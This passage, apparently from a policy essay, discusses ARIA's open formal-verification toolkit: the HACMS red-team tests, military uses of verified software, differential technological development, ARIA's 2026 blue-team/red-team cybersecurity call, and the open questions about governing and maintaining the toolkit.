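Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

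For the next, harder test, the researchers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, which the verified kernel seL4 kept apart. They gave the red team full control of the partition that ran the camera software. The red team destroyed that software during a flight but couldn't affect anything the quadcopter needed to keep flying.

DARPA's *HACMS* describes a similar test on a Boeing helicopter with two pilots on board. The red team had quickly taken over the original helicopter, although Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune to cyberattack. The team failed against the verified version, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

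These results also suggest that publishing a specification and its proof does little to help an attacker if the proof covers the right things. DARPA also published the quadcopter's code, so HACMS is a fair precedent for ARIA's release.

It has limits, because the red team couldn't attack the hardware and each test lasted only six weeks. Fisher and colleagues also warn that a proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false. Their example is a 2011 report of 325 bugs in various compilers (programs that translate source code for a machine). Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but they were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware.

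### Reliable software in weapons

The main argument against openness is that people are more willing to use a system when tools have made it reliable. HACMS also gives the clearest evidence for this argument. In its last phase, researchers studied how to apply the methods to ground robots, self-driving military transport vehicles and networked weapons. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that suppliers would then apply their new skills to insulin pumps and pacemakers.

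According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the US Air Force will use formal-methods tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone. A typical software upgrade for an older weapon can require 12 to 18 months of testing. The project is meant to shorten this testing and make the drone harder to hack. It should run for about two years, so we don't yet know how much time the tools save.

The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* recounts a conversation between Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, and DARPA's director just after she had seen an autonomous test helicopter. She first asked how to stop an enemy from hacking such a machine and turning it on its owners, and the director answered by describing HACMS. Fear of losing control of a weapon is a reason not to deploy it, and a good proof removes part of that fear.

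Many people would welcome more secure weapons for a democratic country, so using the tools for weapons should not always count as misuse. But an open licence lets every government use the same tools.

A checker could make agents in general much more reliable. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and has to get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job. It will finish about 37% of its jobs. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes in time for the agent to correct them, it will finish about 90%. The calculation is the same whatever the job. Few organisations would deploy the first agent for serious work, but many would deploy the second.

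Nobody at ARIA will review the specifications that people write with the toolkit. The planned machine-learning organisation could have refused customers with harmful purposes, but a permissive licence includes no such check. Lone attackers have little need for proofs, so the main beneficiaries would be organisations that want assurance before they act, such as armies and large companies. The richest of these already have alternatives, as DARPA's tools show. ARIA's release would therefore make the most difference to smaller states and companies, including many of the hospitals and water utilities that most need better defences.

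Better AI models would also make the toolkit more useful for every purpose. Dalrymple presented this as an advantage, but it makes the release harder to judge. If a model can prove only one goal in 20, the toolkit adds little to what it can do. A later model that proves 19 in 20 could do far more with the same code, which ARIA could not withdraw. A release therefore has to be safe for the models of 2029 as well as those of 2026. But a model that strong might be able to write its own version of the toolkit, in which case ARIA's release would matter only for the few years before such a model exists.

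### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is an established idea for cases in which a technology both reduces and increases risk. Nielsen (2024) defines it as slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The practice may be much older. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities in the hope of making wars of conquest impractical.

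*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of technology worth speeding up: defences, safety measures and less risky substitutes. It gives low-emission energy as an example of deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive. The approach works only if somebody can predict a technology's effects and influence its timing, and the paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

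ARIA's toolkit could contribute to all three. A verified firewall is a defence, a gatekeeper is a safety measure, and a certified single-purpose agent could replace a general-purpose one. But the same code also helps with the uses that worry critics, and ARIA can't release it for one set of uses before the other. ARIA has more control through its choice of what to build with the toolkit, because a verified firewall is much more useful to defenders than a general theorem prover. The principle therefore supports ARIA's turn to cybersecurity more clearly than it supports the open licence.

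Releasing the toolkit can help or harm, depending on how quickly defenders act. In an invented example, without the toolkit, a certain kind of attack on hospitals becomes cheap to carry out after 24 months, and hospitals finish replacing the vulnerable software after 72, so they are exposed for 48 months. The toolkit brings the attack forward by six months. If it also brings the replacement forward by 24 months, the exposure falls to 30 months. If hospitals are slow to adopt new software and finish only three months earlier, the exposure rises to 51 months.

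The principle is harder to apply when safety research makes AI itself more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. People still disagree about whether developing it was good on balance.

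Dalrymple deliberately offered ARIA's toolkit to frontier laboratories as training material. How much this matters depends on whether models trained to write proofs also get better at other work, which is still unknown. ARIA could reduce the risk by publishing the proof checker but not a large library of problems to train on. That would conflict with another of its aims, because outsiders can't trust a verified system unless they can read its specification and proof, and well-written specifications are the training material that laboratories lack.

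### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA has applied these arguments in its cybersecurity projects. In May 2026, it offered £20m for work in two tracks. Three to six teams, which ARIA calls blue teams, would write important security software with machine-checked proofs. One red team, independent of the blue teams, would attack the results.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a blue team builds and verifies a component while the red team watches, with full access to the work. The red team then spends a week trying to break the component and writes a report detailed enough for the blue team to reproduce any successful attack. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. Each blue team can expect to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, because ARIA wants AI to do most of the work of finding proofs.

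One of ARIA's example targets is a control program for a virtual private network, which gives an organisation's devices encrypted connections to one another. The program decides which devices may connect. The blue team would have to prove that only authorised devices can reach a given machine, even when somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. ARIA would assume that the encryption itself works.

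ARIA argues that defenders can beat attackers. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one way into a system, while defenders have to close them all. But a remote attacker can only send data to a program, and the program can respond only in ways its code allows. If a team specifies all acceptable behaviour and proves that the program never departs from it, the attacker has no flaw left to exploit.

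That argument is correct for the attacks it covers, but it leaves out tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical attacks. ARIA cites estimates that remote attacks on software account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the losses, but they would let defenders focus more on the rest.

Timing is a bigger problem, because attackers can search for flaws in software people already use, while a verified replacement protects nobody until people install it. AI is making that search much easier. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that a later Claude model found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because it was easier to write new code and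 its proof together. Claude's proofs about 123 existing libraries show that AI has weakened that advice, but they mostly rule out crashes.

ARIA designed the call to encourage adoption. It judges teams partly on whether anyone is likely to adopt their work, and it is particularly interested in components that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them. Teams own the software they build, but if they take no steps towards selling or deploying it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence. Every team must publish all its specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

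Attackers can learn from a published specification which assumptions a proof relies on, and a sensible attacker will start with those. The red team is supposed to look there first, since ARIA asks it to concentrate on gaps in specifications and on failures when software is installed. ARIA is therefore also paying for skill at using AI to find weaknesses. The risk seems acceptable because the builders of the systems under attack have agreed to the attacks and receive the red team's findings.

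ARIA is still accepting proposals from blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November 2026 as the deadline for telling autumn applicants the result. The first projects were due to start only in September, so it is too early to say whether their software resists attack as well as the HACMS helicopter did.

### Governing and maintaining an open toolkit

The sociotechnical strand is now mainly responsible for questions of misuse. ARIA says the strand's purpose is to make sure that the technologies serve humanity and that representative groups of people can govern them. Ammann has added the questions of how institutions can remain accountable once they rely on such tools, and how to reduce the harms instead of leaving other people to bear them.

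Under the 2024 plan, the researchers would have examined the release decisions of an organisation that could refuse release. That organisation no longer exists, so the researchers have less power to act on their answers. ARIA could forbid harmful uses in the toolkit's licence, but an attacker would ignore the ban, and a cautious hospital might avoid the software because of it. Companies that sell access to frontier models can still refuse suspicious requests, but only from people who use their models.

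Restrictions therefore make most sense for the material that people create with the toolkit. The languages and the checker do little harm by themselves, and nobody should trust a checker they can't inspect. A detailed model of a real power grid, or a report on an unrepaired weakness, gives an attacker much more direct help and is far less useful to the general public. Ammann's rules allow sensitive parts of an application to stay private.

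Open release also requires someone to maintain the code, and ARIA hasn't settled who will. Under the June 2025 timetable, the toolkit's developers would finish in August or September 2027 and hand over maintenance to the machine-learning organisation. Cancelling the award left the toolkit without that maintainer, and Ammann lists maintenance among the questions she is still trying to answer. Lean's volunteers and staff fixed its recent bugs quickly. If nobody does the same for ARIA's checker after 2027, anyone who finds a similar bug could use it to obtain a valid-looking certificate for an unsafe system.
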